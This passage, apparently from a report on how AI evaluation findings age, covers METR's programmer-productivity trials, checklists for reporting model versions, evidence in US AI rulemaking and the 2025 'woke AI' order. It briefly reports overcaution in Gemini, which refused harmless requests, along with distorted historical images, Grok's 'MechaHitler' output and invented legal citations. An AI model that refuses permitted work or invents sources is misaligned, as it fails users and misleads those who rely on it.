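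Other problems arose during the work. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. Others found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR (2026) concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than the estimates, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup had grown.

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, but that doesn't show that nothing changed between the trials. Judging that requires an interval for the change itself. If the first trial's estimate and the one for the returning developers were independent, the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell by about 31%, with an interval from roughly 5% to 50%, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. This calculation is rough because the ten developers who returned may differ from the six who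 didn't. Comparing the ten with their own earlier results would be fairer.

The second trial changed too much at once for a bridging test. The tools were newer, as intended, but the pay, the tasks and most of the participants were also different, and no group used the early-2025 tools for comparison. Some of this was unavoidable, because the original test needed people willing to work without AI, and the spread of AI had made them hard to find.

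*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tries to correct for the missing people and tasks and raises the estimated overall speedup from 6% to 20%. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favored a large speedup and does not present 20% as a best guess.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, misreports the follow-up. It says the original group's estimate was "essentially unchanged", when it went from 19% slower to 18% faster. METR may have caused the mistake by describing the new result in its post as "a speedup of -18%", which a reader could easily take for an 18% slowdown.

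### What the evidence now supports

It is no longer safe to say that current AI tools slow experienced programmers down. The first trial is still evidence that the tools of early 2025 slowed these 16 developers down on their own projects. The second trial makes a speedup by late 2025 likely, but doesn't give a reliable estimate of its size. Neither trial covers the models released in 2026.

Other kinds of evidence point to gains, but of very different sizes. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR doubts that the gains are this large, partly because developers in the first trial had overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points. Its own staff, who knew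 about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group.

Records of actual work avoid some of the problems with memory. METR (2026) analyzed seven staff members' coding sessions from January 2026 and estimated that AI had sped up their tasks by a factor of about 1.5 to 13. A language model guessed how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR treats the result as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

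Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the companies' software output did not rise as much. With AI agents, review was the bottleneck because colleagues took longer to check the code and asked for more revisions. A developer could finish tasks faster while the company gained much less, so the study doesn't contradict either METR trial.

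METR's newest design comes closest to a bridging test. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published in November, researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

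Nobody had to work without AI or choose which tasks to submit, so the design avoids the second trial's main problems. But it compares only two models, so it can't show how either compares with no AI. Everyone also worked on the same program, so adding participants would make the 1.8 figure more precise for that program but wouldn't show whether it holds for another.

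## Writing a finding so that its limits are kept

METR's researchers listed six conclusions that their first programming trial did not support. The list helps anyone who opens the paper, but most people see only a sentence or two copied from it. They are more likely to see a limit if the copied sentence includes it.

### One result in four sentences

Suppose the full name of the snapshot in the tax study is x-2026-01-10. The researchers could report the same result in any of these ways:

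| Wording | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|
| In March 2026, x-2026-01-10 answered 60 of 200 income tax questions incorrectly, without web search or a reasoning mode. | This build did this, in this setup, in that month. |
| X answered 30% of income tax questions incorrectly. | Some build of X did this at some time before publication. The reader can't tell how precise the figure is or whether search would have helped. |
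| X gets 30% of income tax questions wrong. | X does this now. The test supports that only until the developer changes X. |
| Language models get income tax questions wrong. | Models in general do this, including untested ones and future ones. A test of one model can't support that. |

A newspaper can replace the snapshot name in the first sentence with "a version of X that came out in January" and lose almost nothing.

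*Generics in science communication* includes an experiment on how people read such sentences. On five-point scales, 432 people, more than half of them with a postgraduate or professional degree, rated conclusions from psychology and medicine. Some conclusions were written as generics, some in the past tense, and some were hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". The researchers also collected 100 responses from two chatbots. On average, past-tense conclusions scored 0.36 points lower than generics for how widely they seemed to apply and 0.05 points higher for credibility. Hedged conclusions scored 0.30 points lower than generics for how widely they seemed to apply and 0.14 points lower for credibility.

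Researchers have little reason to worry that the past tense will make a result sound weak. But it had only a modest effect on how widely readers applied a result, and the effect was smaller for laypeople than for psychologists and biomedical researchers. Tense alone won't stop a general reader from applying a result too widely, so the sentence should also name the model and the date.

One participant objected that the past tense could suggest that a treatment "used to be effective but now it is not". That suggestion would be misleading about most drugs, but it is often a fair warning about a language model, because the next version may well behave differently.

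When asked to choose the best wording for a finding, 64% of human participants picked "this study suggests" and only 6% picked an unqualified generalization. ChatGPT-5 picked the unqualified generalization 52% of the time. The tenses in an abstract are worth checking after a chatbot has polished it.

### The model or the date in the title

The title of METR's first paper on programmers refers to "Early-2025 AI", so someone who reads only the title still learns how old the evidence is. Specialists can also date a test from the model's name, but many other readers don't know when GPT-4o came out. A title written for a wide audience should include at least the year of the test.

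News coverage of mouse studies gives some idea of whether such details reach the public. *What's not in the news headlines or titles of Alzheimer disease articles?* (Triunfol and Gouveia, 2021) examined 623 Alzheimer's papers that used mice. When a paper's title mentioned mice, 46.2% of the news headlines did too, compared with 10.4% when the title did not. Most of this gap came from headlines that copied the paper's title word for word, nearly all of them on one specialist website. Among the other headlines, the shares were 19.9% and 13.6%.

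The papers that left mice out of the title got more attention. People tweeted about them roughly twice as often, and among papers with any news coverage, they averaged 3.9 stories each, compared with 3.0 for papers that named mice. The papers may have differed in other ways, but authors could reasonably fear that a more exact title will lose them readers. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* reports a similar advantage for overselling.

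Journal rules may not be enough to counter this incentive. Eight of the 156 journals in the mouse study required authors to name the species in the title. These eight journals published 34 of the papers that received news coverage, and 11 of those papers still left the species out of the title.

Stating a result in the title may not make the result more convincing, though. In *Do declarative titles affect readers' perceptions of research findings?*, a randomized trial with 144 participants, such titles had no significant effect on readers' confidence in the findings.

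### Caveats in press releases

The best test of whether more careful press releases lead to more careful news is a randomized trial by Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine British press offices sent the team 312 releases about health research before issuing them. The team randomly assigned each release to one of four groups:

- In the first group, they suggested changes to the headline and main claim to match the evidence, for example "may increase" instead of "increases" for a correlation.
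- In the second, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could establish cause and effect.
- In the third, they suggested both.
- In the fourth, they suggested only an unimportant change of wording.

The press offices could refuse any suggestion. The team then examined 2,257 news stories based on the releases.

| News stories in which | Team suggested the change | Team did not suggest it | Final release had the wording | Final release lacked it |
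|---|---|---|---|---|
| The headline matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| The main claim matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| A sentence addressed cause and effect | 15% | 10% | 20% | Under 1% |

Comparing releases with and without suggestions is the fair test, because the team assigned suggestions at random. The differences were small, and only the one for headlines was statistically significant. It came entirely from the group that got both suggestions, where 62% of headlines matched the evidence, compared with 49% in the group that got suggestions only for the claims and 52% in the control group.

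The trial had little chance of finding more because the final releases differed much less between groups than the team had planned. Press offices turned down many suggestions, and many releases were already cautious before the team saw them.

The differences are far larger when releases are compared by their final content, but this may be partly because cautious press officers handle different kinds of research. For the added sentence, at least, the two comparisons are consistent. It appeared in about 40% of the releases for which the team had suggested it and 17% of the others, a difference of 23 percentage points. If a fifth of the resulting stories repeat it, the difference in the news should be about 5 points. The randomized comparison found a difference of that size, though it could also be due to chance.

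Adams and colleagues found no sign that caution reduces coverage. With or without suggested changes to the claims, 55% of releases led to at least one story. When the added sentence was suggested, 53% did, compared with 56% when it was not, a difference well within chance. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* had earlier reported coverage for 63% of releases with a caveat about cause and 47% of those without one. For caveats about advice, coverage was slightly lower with one (48%) than without (56%), but only 29 releases had one.

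Press offices may also improve without anyone editing their drafts. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared releases from before and after the well-publicized 2014 study that traced much exaggeration to press offices. The share that presented a correlation as a cause fell from 28% in early 2014 to 13% in early 2015. With only 98 releases and no control group, the fall could be a natural fluctuation, especially as the share was 19% in 2011.

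These studies suggest that a finding's limits should go in its main claim. When a press release had a suitably worded main claim, two-thirds of news stories did too, but only a fifth of stories repeated a separate caveat when the release included one. None of the studies involved language models, and reporters may repeat a caveat about a model's version more or less often than one about causation. The tax researchers' press release could open with "A version of the AI model X that came out in January gave wrong answers to 60 of 200 income tax questions in a test in March". A reporter would have to rewrite that sentence to turn it into a claim about "AI", while a caveat in the ninth paragraph is easy to cut.

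### VERSIO-AI, applied to the tax study

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for papers that test language models. The next table applies it to the invented study.

| Item | Entry for the tax study |
|---|---|
| 1. Exact model version | x-2026-01-10 |
| 2. Provider and access method | X's developer, through the API |
| 3. Test dates | 9 to 13 March 2026 |
| 4. Tier within the model family, and why | The full-size X, because Helper used it in March; X mini not tested |
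| 5. Capability frame | A model in everyday use; no claim about the best available |
| 6. Comparison | None |
| 7. Reasoning mode | Off |
| 8. Reasoning effort | Not applicable |
| 9. Tools and search | None |
| 10. Surrounding software and conversation structure | None; a new conversation for each question |
| 11. Prompting strategy | The question alone, without examples |
| 12. Sampling settings and runs | Default settings; one run per question |
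| 13. Match between conclusion and evidence | Conclusion limited to this snapshot and setup |

The capability frame in item 5 is the group of models a paper's claims cover: the frontier, models in everyday use, or one tier. A test of a small, cheap model fails this item if the researchers present it as evidence about the frontier.

Filling in the table can also expose a problem with the headline. The tax researchers used the API with search switched off, so they have no direct evidence about Helper, which adds its own instructions and may look things up.

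Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject without review any paper that fails item 1, 5 or 7. Authors could cover all three in about two sentences of the methods section. But the checklist's separate specification lists items 1 and 3 as the grounds for rejection, and the two versions still conflict. The test date in item 3 should be compulsory, because item 1 requires only the most exact name the provider offers. That name may be a floating one, in which case the date is the best clue to which build was tested.

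The two sentences should also appear in the abstract, since press officers and reporters often read only that. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% reported in the abstract whether it was on.

### TRIPOD-LLM and Iacono's six practices

TRIPOD-LLM is a much longer medical guideline, with 19 main items and 50 subitems. It grew out of rules for reporting statistical models that predict a diagnosis or the course of a disease. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that none of the established guidelines, including TRIPOD-LLM, covers the most common kind of study, in which researchers try an existing model on a practical task.

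A medical researcher who tests a chatbot can reasonably use TRIPOD-LLM and add the VERSIO-AI items on reasoning mode and tier. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) describe TRIPOD-LLM as covering studies that develop, fine-tune and evaluate language models, and reviewers already apply it to such work, so a reading that excludes chatbot tests seems too strict.

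Both checklists describe a study as the researchers carried it out. Iacono also deals with what happens to its claims afterwards, and recommends six practices:

1. Say how current the claim needs to be. It may record one moment, describe what models can do now, describe a product in use, or report something about people that should outlast the model.
2. Publish "Model Facts", which cover much the same details as VERSIO-AI, along with the region and the cost.
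3. When the journal accepts the paper, add a frontier note that lists relevant new models and product changes since the test and says which conclusions they might affect.
4. For claims that are both important and likely to change, plan a small bridging test in advance.
5. Leave the original analysis as it was, and publish later tests as dated versions.
6. Name a date or event that will prompt the next review, and write results in dated sentences.

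If the journal accepts the tax paper in October, its frontier note could read: "X2 came out on 1 September 2026 and can search the web. We have not tested it. Search could change the 30% figure." The note takes a few minutes to write and gives a reader in November most of what they need to avoid misusing the result.

Iacono followed these practices in the paper that proposed them. The paper's note, dated ten days after data collection ended, lists two new Google models, explains why they don't affect the results, and sets the next review for July 2027 at the latest. But Iacono had worked with GPT-5.6 Sol Pro in the ChatGPT app, which did not show the exact build, so the Model Facts could not include it.

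### Whether authors follow checklists

Nobody has yet tested whether VERSIO-AI or Iacono's practices improve papers, and the record of older checklists is discouraging. Ko and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the 2025 audit of 159 medical papers) compared 74 reports of randomized trials in which people used generative AI for medical purposes with CONSORT-AI, a 2020 guideline for trials of AI. Only 17 reports (23%) fully met the item on the version used. The item also covers whether the version changed during the trial, so many of the other reports may at least name a model. The nine reports that cited the guideline did better on some items, such as data sharing, but still had major technical gaps.

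The guideline was written for conventional AI and doesn't require reports to include the system prompt or other settings that shape a language model's answers. A report could therefore follow it completely and still leave out what another team would need to repeat the trial.

Reporting guidelines for language model studies have had little time to spread. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies, of which one cited the TRIPOD-LLM guideline and none gave its prompts in full. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* found that studies of kidney medicine often left out details of the model and the prompts.

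Making a checklist compulsory doesn't guarantee better papers. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and Sena, 2019) tested whether authors would follow ARRIVE, a checklist for animal research, more closely if they had to fill it in when they submitted a paper. They did not, according to a summary in *Quality of Reporting in Preclinical Urethral Tissue Engineering Studies*.

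Authors can treat a checklist as a formality. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* looked at 250 studies from 2018. Eighteen claimed to comply with ARRIVE, but none came close to full compliance. Three included a completed checklist, but the entries did not always match the paper. The same review cites evidence that a compulsory checklist improved reporting at ten Nature journals, whereas the urethral review reports that a policy change at that publisher made no substantial difference to overall compliance.

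An editor can check a model name, a test date and a reasoning mode against the paper in a few minutes, so a short list may work better than a long one, though this is untested.

### Costs, and wording that is too narrow

Iacono acknowledges that rerunning a study after every release would be expensive and often pointless. Even one test of a frontier model can strain a small budget. Gringras and Salahshoor worry that researchers who can't afford API access will keep testing older, cheaper models, while a few rich laboratories with ties to industry test the newest ones. They want funders to pay for access, though they haven't estimated how much this would help.

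A journal that required frontier models would make this inequality worse. It would also discourage replications and deliberate studies of older models, which Gabashvili wants to protect. Journals can instead ask every author for a frontier note, which doesn't require rerunning any experiments.

A more serious objection is that very specific wording can hide a general pattern. Suppose the tax researchers had tested 13 models from six companies and all 13 did worse on questions involving two tax years. A sentence about x-2026-01-10 alone would leave out their most useful result. They could write, "In March 2026, all 13 models we tested, from six companies, made more mistakes when a question involved two tax years." If they expect later models to have the same trouble, they can say so in a separate sentence and explain why.

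Gringras and Salahshoor estimated that about half of abstracts make class-level claims, but they counted claims based on many leading models the same as claims based on a single weak model. Some of the broad claims they counted may therefore be justified.

### Publishing early or waiting for review

Gabashvili argues that researchers should separate the release of evidence from its formal approval. They could publish the model names, test dates, methods, code and raw answers as a numbered version as soon as these are ready, and a journal could assess the study later. Faster peer review alone would help less, because most of the delay comes before a journal receives the manuscript.

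The same finding weakens the case for preprints, because posting one can't recover the time already spent on approval, testing and writing. Gabashvili mentions a survey in which researchers spent a median of 14 hours formatting each manuscript, but saving those hours would barely shorten a delay of many months. Gabashvili did not test the proposed system.

Early release also puts unreviewed results into the news, as happened with the prime number test of GPT-4. Outside critics found the flaw in that test within weeks, but most preprints get far less scrutiny, so a journal's reviewers may be the first outsiders to check their methods.

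Iacono proposes using both a preprint, which would carry the dated measurements and any later bridging tests, and a journal, which would examine the design, the ethics and the conclusions meant to last. This suits language models well, because a measurement loses much of its value when it is published late, but publishing quickly does not fix a flawed method. The proposal depends on having enough qualified reviewers, and Iacono did not measure whether there are enough. People would also have to say which version they are citing, because the figures can change between the preprint and the journal version, as they did in the study of invented answers about court cases.

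Publishing a finding early doesn't ensure that later descriptions keep its limits. The Oxford health study had been public for ten months when a press release applied its conclusion to "current LLMs".

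## Checking the evidence behind laws and official guidance

Many officials who write rules about AI rely on studies that other people bring to them rather than testing models themselves. Once a finding is in a law or guidance document, it can stay there for years. Sometimes a legislator has to ask for the evidence, as two Australian senators did with the summarizing trial by ASIC, the companies regulator. In the United States, much of the evidence arrives through public comments.

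### Who brings studies to US agencies

A US agency that plans a new rule generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Agencies also ask for information before drafting anything. Anyone can respond. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on AI from 40 dockets, the public files in which agencies collect these responses. The study included only dockets that led to a government response, such as guidance or a report, and left out comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals.

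A language model extracted the sources that each comment cited. About a fifth of its extractions did not match those of human annotators, so the counts are approximate. The next table compares comments of equal length, with businesses set at 1.

| Commenter | Sources of all kinds | Research articles | Total research citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 748 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 | 443 |
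| Civil society organizations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1,302 |
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 | 1,146 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 173 |

The figure of 5.6 for government bodies is very uncertain, with an interval from about 2 to 14. The difference between trade associations and businesses in citing research could easily be due to chance.

Earlier researchers warned that companies could use large amounts of technical information to gain control over AI rules. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in the comments, where businesses mostly cited websites. Companies can still influence officials through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress. The study doesn't show how commenters used a source or whether an agency acted on it. Tran and colleagues mention an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding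 text.

Tran and colleagues found that preprints made up 41.9% of the 4,451 citations to research, and peer-reviewed articles the rest. They classified each article by its status on the day the commenter submitted the comment. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. No type of commenter cited preprints at a reliably higher rate than another.

Preprints tend to test newer models than journal articles do, so they give officials more recent evidence, but reviewers may not have checked it yet. A comment also stays the same when researchers revise the figures it cites, as happened with the rates of invented answers about court cases. So an official who reads an old comment should look up the latest version of each important study it cites.

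Several comments may also rely on the same few experiments. Of 779 commenters, 38 made 54.8% of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64.1% of it was in preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. Citing one's own work is often reasonable, since the people who ran a test know it best, but an official who counts the comments supporting a claim may overestimate how many separate tests there were.

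Tran and colleagues did not record which models the cited studies had tested, so their data can't show how old the evidence was when it reached the agencies. An official would have to work that out study by study.

### Four questions about an official claim

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The brief responds to companies that test a model on a narrow task and then announce a broad ability. For example, people often use results on GPQA, a respected set of science questions, to support claims about "reasoning". An arithmetic test can support the claim that a model works as a calculator, but it can't establish that the model is intelligent. The brief focuses on claims about ability, though its method also works for claims about risk.

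A claim can pass all three questions and still be out of date, so we need a fourth: is it still true? In the invented tax study example, suppose a draft law repeats the minister's statement that AI gets a third of tax questions wrong.

1. What does the draft claim? It gives a failure rate for AI in general.
2. What did the researchers test? They put 200 questions to one snapshot of X in March, with web search and reasoning switched off.
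3. Do the two match? No, because one snapshot can't represent all AI.
4. Is it still so? Nobody knows until someone tests X2, the model that now runs Helper.

The drafters could fix the mismatch by naming the version of X and the month, but a legislator still couldn't tell from the sentence whether taxpayers should trust Helper today.

### The 2025 order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register (2025) published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that developers built according to two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The opening section presents diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a threat to reliable AI and gives three examples:

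- A major model "changed the race or sex of historical figures" in images, including the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, "because it was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy".
- Another model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races.
- A model asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

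The order gives no names, dates or sources for these incidents, so readers can't tell from its text what anyone tested. *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* (Crouse, 2025) identifies Google's Gemini and Meta's Imagine as the systems behind the altered historical figures. The New Republic's *AI Doesn’t Spout MAGA Propaganda. No Wonder Donald Trump Hates It* attributes the nuclear answer to Gemini.

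The Gemini images are the best documented of the three examples. They came from ordinary users who tried prompts and shared the strangest results, so they don't show how often the feature failed. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a Google senior vice president explained that the feature ran on an image model called Imagen 2 and that the Gemini app was separate from the company's underlying AI models. The order governs large language models, which it defines by their ability to produce "natural-language responses", so its best-known example is a poor match for its rules, although people did reach the image feature through a chatbot. The nuclear answer fits better because it was text.

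The order is partly right about the cause. Raghavan confirmed that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to account for prompts where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Deliberate tuning contributed to the false images, but that does not prove that Google meant to sacrifice accuracy. *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025), an Associated Press story in The Star, quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, a Trump adviser who believed that Google did mean to, calling the result "100% intentional" and describing teams at such companies that write these policies into their systems.

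Google paused Gemini's image tool quickly but took longer to replace it than the phrase "quickly fixed" suggests. According to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024), users began posting the images on a Wednesday, and Google had paused the feature by Thursday, 22 February 2024. Legal Insurrection's *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI* notes that a new version followed about six months later. The blog supports the order but concedes that 18 months is "practically an eternity" in AI. The incident was 17 months old when Trump signed the order.

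Critics argued that the order addressed a problem that no longer existed. A writer for The New Republic asked several chatbots for pictures of Vikings after the order came out, got no Black ones, and concluded that Google had fixed the nuclear answer too. This is some evidence of a change, but it is as informal as the original complaints. The essay doesn't give the number of prompts or the model versions, and the new nuclear answer it quotes came from Claude, while the old one came from Gemini. A better check would have been to give Gemini the old prompts many times and count the results.

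Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, wrote to the heads of AI companies urging them to fight the order (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). He called it "factually baseless" and blamed it on an "erroneous belief" about "today's AI chatbots". He complained, with some justification, that his opponents relied on anecdotes, but his letter cites no test of today's chatbots either. Its main counterexample is a post by Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, saying that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right. A chatbot's description of its own training is weak evidence about that training.

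The digital rights group EFF opposed the order, citing figures about the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 80% of the generator's pictures of inmates, the person had darker skin, although people of color make up less than half of US prisoners. EFF doesn't give a date or a model version, and it too uses an image model in an argument about language models.

The reply to the critics is that an incident that no longer occurs can still illustrate a practice that does. Rinkerman (2025), a lawyer, argues this way in *Winning the Race* about the government's AI Action Plan, which came out on the same day as the order. He regards the Gemini images as harmless in themselves but useful as a warning, because the people who build AI systems can affect far more serious decisions. He adds that Adobe's image tool, Firefly, had produced similar pictures. If two companies made the same mistake, the cause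 was probably a common way of tuning models rather than one team's carelessness.

This reply is right that developers still choose how to tune their models and that users still can't see most of those choices. But that supports only a claim about what developers can do, which doesn't establish what current models produce. To find out whether a model on sale now has a similar fault, an agency needs that model's instructions and up-to-date test results.

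The order's drafters chose examples that were one-sided as well as old. Rozenshtein (2025), in *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*, observes that the order leaves out Grok, which had called itself "MechaHitler" in text output only weeks earlier. Gizmodo notes that the order also omits the biases against people of color that many models display.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, describes the order's opening section as apparently nonbinding and writes that the rest of the order reads as if that section did not exist. Under the binding part, a company can satisfy the neutrality principle largely by disclosing documents, such as the hidden instructions its model receives and its evaluation results. An agency would need these documents to check a current model. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the order does not even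 prohibit an ideological agenda, as long as the company discloses it.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) doesn't mention the three incidents. It also restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", which the order had included. Agencies must ask companies for four things:

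- a policy on acceptable use;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

These duties would be the same if the order left out the three incidents. But the documents that agencies collect can also go out of date. A model card describes the build its developer tested, and OMB only advises agencies to consider asking for new disclosures when a company adds features. Hickok (2026) also criticized the guidance for letting companies evaluate themselves.

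User reports have the same weakness as the Gemini images. One offensive answer proves that a product can produce it, but not how often. An agency that receives such a report should save the prompt, the date and the model name, then repeat the prompt before it accuses the company of a violation. A contract may depend on the result. If an agency ends a contract for noncompliance, the order lets it charge the company for the cost of removing the model.

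### Biological risk in two documents from July 2024

Officials handled the age of evidence more carefully in two documents on a more dangerous subject. The first, NIST AI 600-1, is voluntary guidance on generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The second, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), is from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy. NTIA had to recommend whether the government should restrict open-weights models, which anyone can download and run.

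Both drew on early-2024 studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. The studies compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet, and found that the models gave little or no added help. Researchers at the research institute RAND, which ran one of the studies, wrote that they were uncertain whether the risk lay "just beyond" what the models of the time could do.

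In its passage on biological weapons, NIST kept that limit, applying the conclusion only to the leading models at the time of the studies. The guidance as a whole covers risks with an "existing empirical evidence base at the time this profile was written", as quoted by Tech Policy Press.

In its *FACT SHEET* (2024), NTIA recommended that the government watch for new risks but not restrict open weights, and it limited this advice to "currently available systems". Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes a warning from NTIA's report that it is "difficult to extrapolate" from current evidence what open models will do.

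The early studies measured planning on paper, not work in a laboratory. While NIST was still drafting its guidance, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) objected that the draft treated the risk too narrowly, as access to information. The center wrote that models already offered "increased access to hands-on expertise" and might become more useful in combination with other tools. This objection falls under the third question, because evidence that a model adds little to a web search is informative about access to facts, but much less so about whether the model can coach someone through practical work.

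A small study can also miss a real effect, so "no significant difference" is a weaker claim than "no difference". The comparison group also becomes outdated, as in the Oxford health study, because people with "only the internet" today may see AI-written answers in their search results.

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released models with extra safeguards because they could no longer rule out that the models would give meaningful biological help to people with little training. Both companies said the safeguards were a precaution and not proof that the models gave such help. On some written tests, newer models did as well as specialists or better. But a randomized trial run in 2025 and published in 2026 found that language models gave novices no significant overall advantage in laboratory work.

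An official who cites the 2024 studies in late 2026 as evidence that current models are safe is relying on tests of models that newer ones surpassed long ago. Writing that science has now established a large increase in risk would also overstate the evidence. The later trial also reflects the models of a particular time, since its participants used those available in mid-2025.

US officials have since returned to the subject. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a January 2025 draft for developers, has an appendix on chemical and biological misuse. But people who quote the older documents may not find the newer one. They can also drop the limit in a single paraphrase. For example, "The US government found no reason to restrict open models" is close to what NTIA recommended, but it omits the words "currently available".

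For open-weights models, that omission could cause serious harm. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a safeguard later, but a developer can't take back model weights that people have already downloaded. If the reassuring evidence goes out of date before a release and officials notice only afterwards, new rules will not undo the release. That is a good reason to check the age of the evidence before each decision about a more capable open model, as well as on a fixed schedule.

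### How much lawyers have to check

A court or bar association might quote the early-2024 rates of invented legal answers in a notice telling lawyers to verify every citation. The figures would be wrong for most current models, but the advice would not depend on them. Either body could add the year and model names, or delete the figures, without changing the instruction.

The age of a test matters more when guidance bases the amount of checking on the tool. The American Bar Association took this approach in Formal Opinion 512, its July 2024 guidance on lawyers' ethical duties when using generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer has to verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarize many long contracts may not need to read them all after testing it on a smaller set and finding its summaries accurate.

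The four questions apply directly to that lawyer:

| Question | The lawyer's answer |
|---|---|
| What is the claim? | The tool's summaries are accurate enough to rely on |
| What did the lawyer test? | A small set of contracts, on a certain date |
| Do the two match? | Yes, if the other contracts are similar in kind and length |
| Is it still so? | Only as long as the vendor has not changed the model or its settings |

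The last answer is the hardest to confirm, because the vendor may replace the model without renaming the tool. A test from March is therefore a poor reason to leave contracts unread in November. The lawyer can ask the vendor what has changed, or read a few more contracts and compare them with the summaries again. Either option takes less time than the original test and far less than reading every contract.

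An exact limit would make the problem worse. A court might, for example, let lawyers check only a sample of their citations if their AI tool invents fewer than 2%. When Liu and colleagues tested free ChatGPT models, the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, invented 1.23% and would have qualified. GPT-5.1, a later default, invented 6.57%. With the same rule and the same product name, the expected number of invented cases in a brief with 40 citations would have risen from about 0.5 to 2.6.

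The prompts in those tests came from filings with known errors, so a court that used the percentages to set a limit would also have to decide whether its lawyers write similar prompts.

### Illustration, justification or numerical basis

These cases differ in how much an official text depends on the finding it cites. A simple check is to reread the text with the finding crossed out.

| Use of the finding | Case | What happens when the finding goes out of date |
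|---|---|---|
| Illustration | The image failures in the "woke AI" order | The duties stay the same, but readers get a wrong impression of current systems |
| Justification | The studies behind NTIA's advice on open weights | The advice loses part of its support and needs a review |
| Numerical basis | The imagined 2% limit for checking citations | The rule may allow or forbid the wrong things as soon as the model changes |

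An outdated illustration is the least harmful, but it can still affect how people apply a rule. "Ideological neutrality" is vague, so an official interpreting it may look for the faults described in the order's opening section. That official could test whether a model depicts Vikings as Black, find that it doesn't, and miss a newer bias. A later document may also cite the order as evidence that AI distorts history, and anyone who traced that claim would find three incidents with no names or dates.

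When a finding serves as a justification for a rule, an official has to ask what else supports the rule. Besides citing the biological studies, NTIA argued that the added risks and benefits of open models were very hard to measure, and that the government should first collect better evidence. Its recommendation could therefore stand without one of the studies, though with less support. Newer evidence may also strengthen a rule. Suppose a court had ordered lawyers to verify citations because of the 2024 rates. The more than 1,000 filings with invented cases that Liu and colleagues knew of would now be a better reason for the order than those rates were.

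When drafters don't explain their reasoning, it can be hard to tell whether a rule depends on a finding it mentions. A percentage in a preamble may look like background even though the drafters used it to set a limit later in the text. Public comments can help, because an agency's docket often contains the study a number came from. If the docket doesn't show how the drafters used the number, it is safest to treat it as a basis for the rule until they confirm that it isn't.

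An agency that can afford only one new test should usually use it to check a numerical limit, since an outdated number can cause wrong decisions every day without anyone noticing. But if evidence is being used to justify an irreversible step, such as the release of a powerful open-weights model, the agency needs to retest that evidence first and have the result before the decision.

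## Writing rules whose evidence can be replaced

Retesting the evidence helps with the current decision, but the resulting rule will apply to models nobody has built yet. Drafters can prepare for this by setting review dates, requiring a new evaluation when a model changes, requiring testing instead of stating a finding in the rule, or moving technical detail into guidance that officials can amend quickly.

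Three current texts combine these methods:

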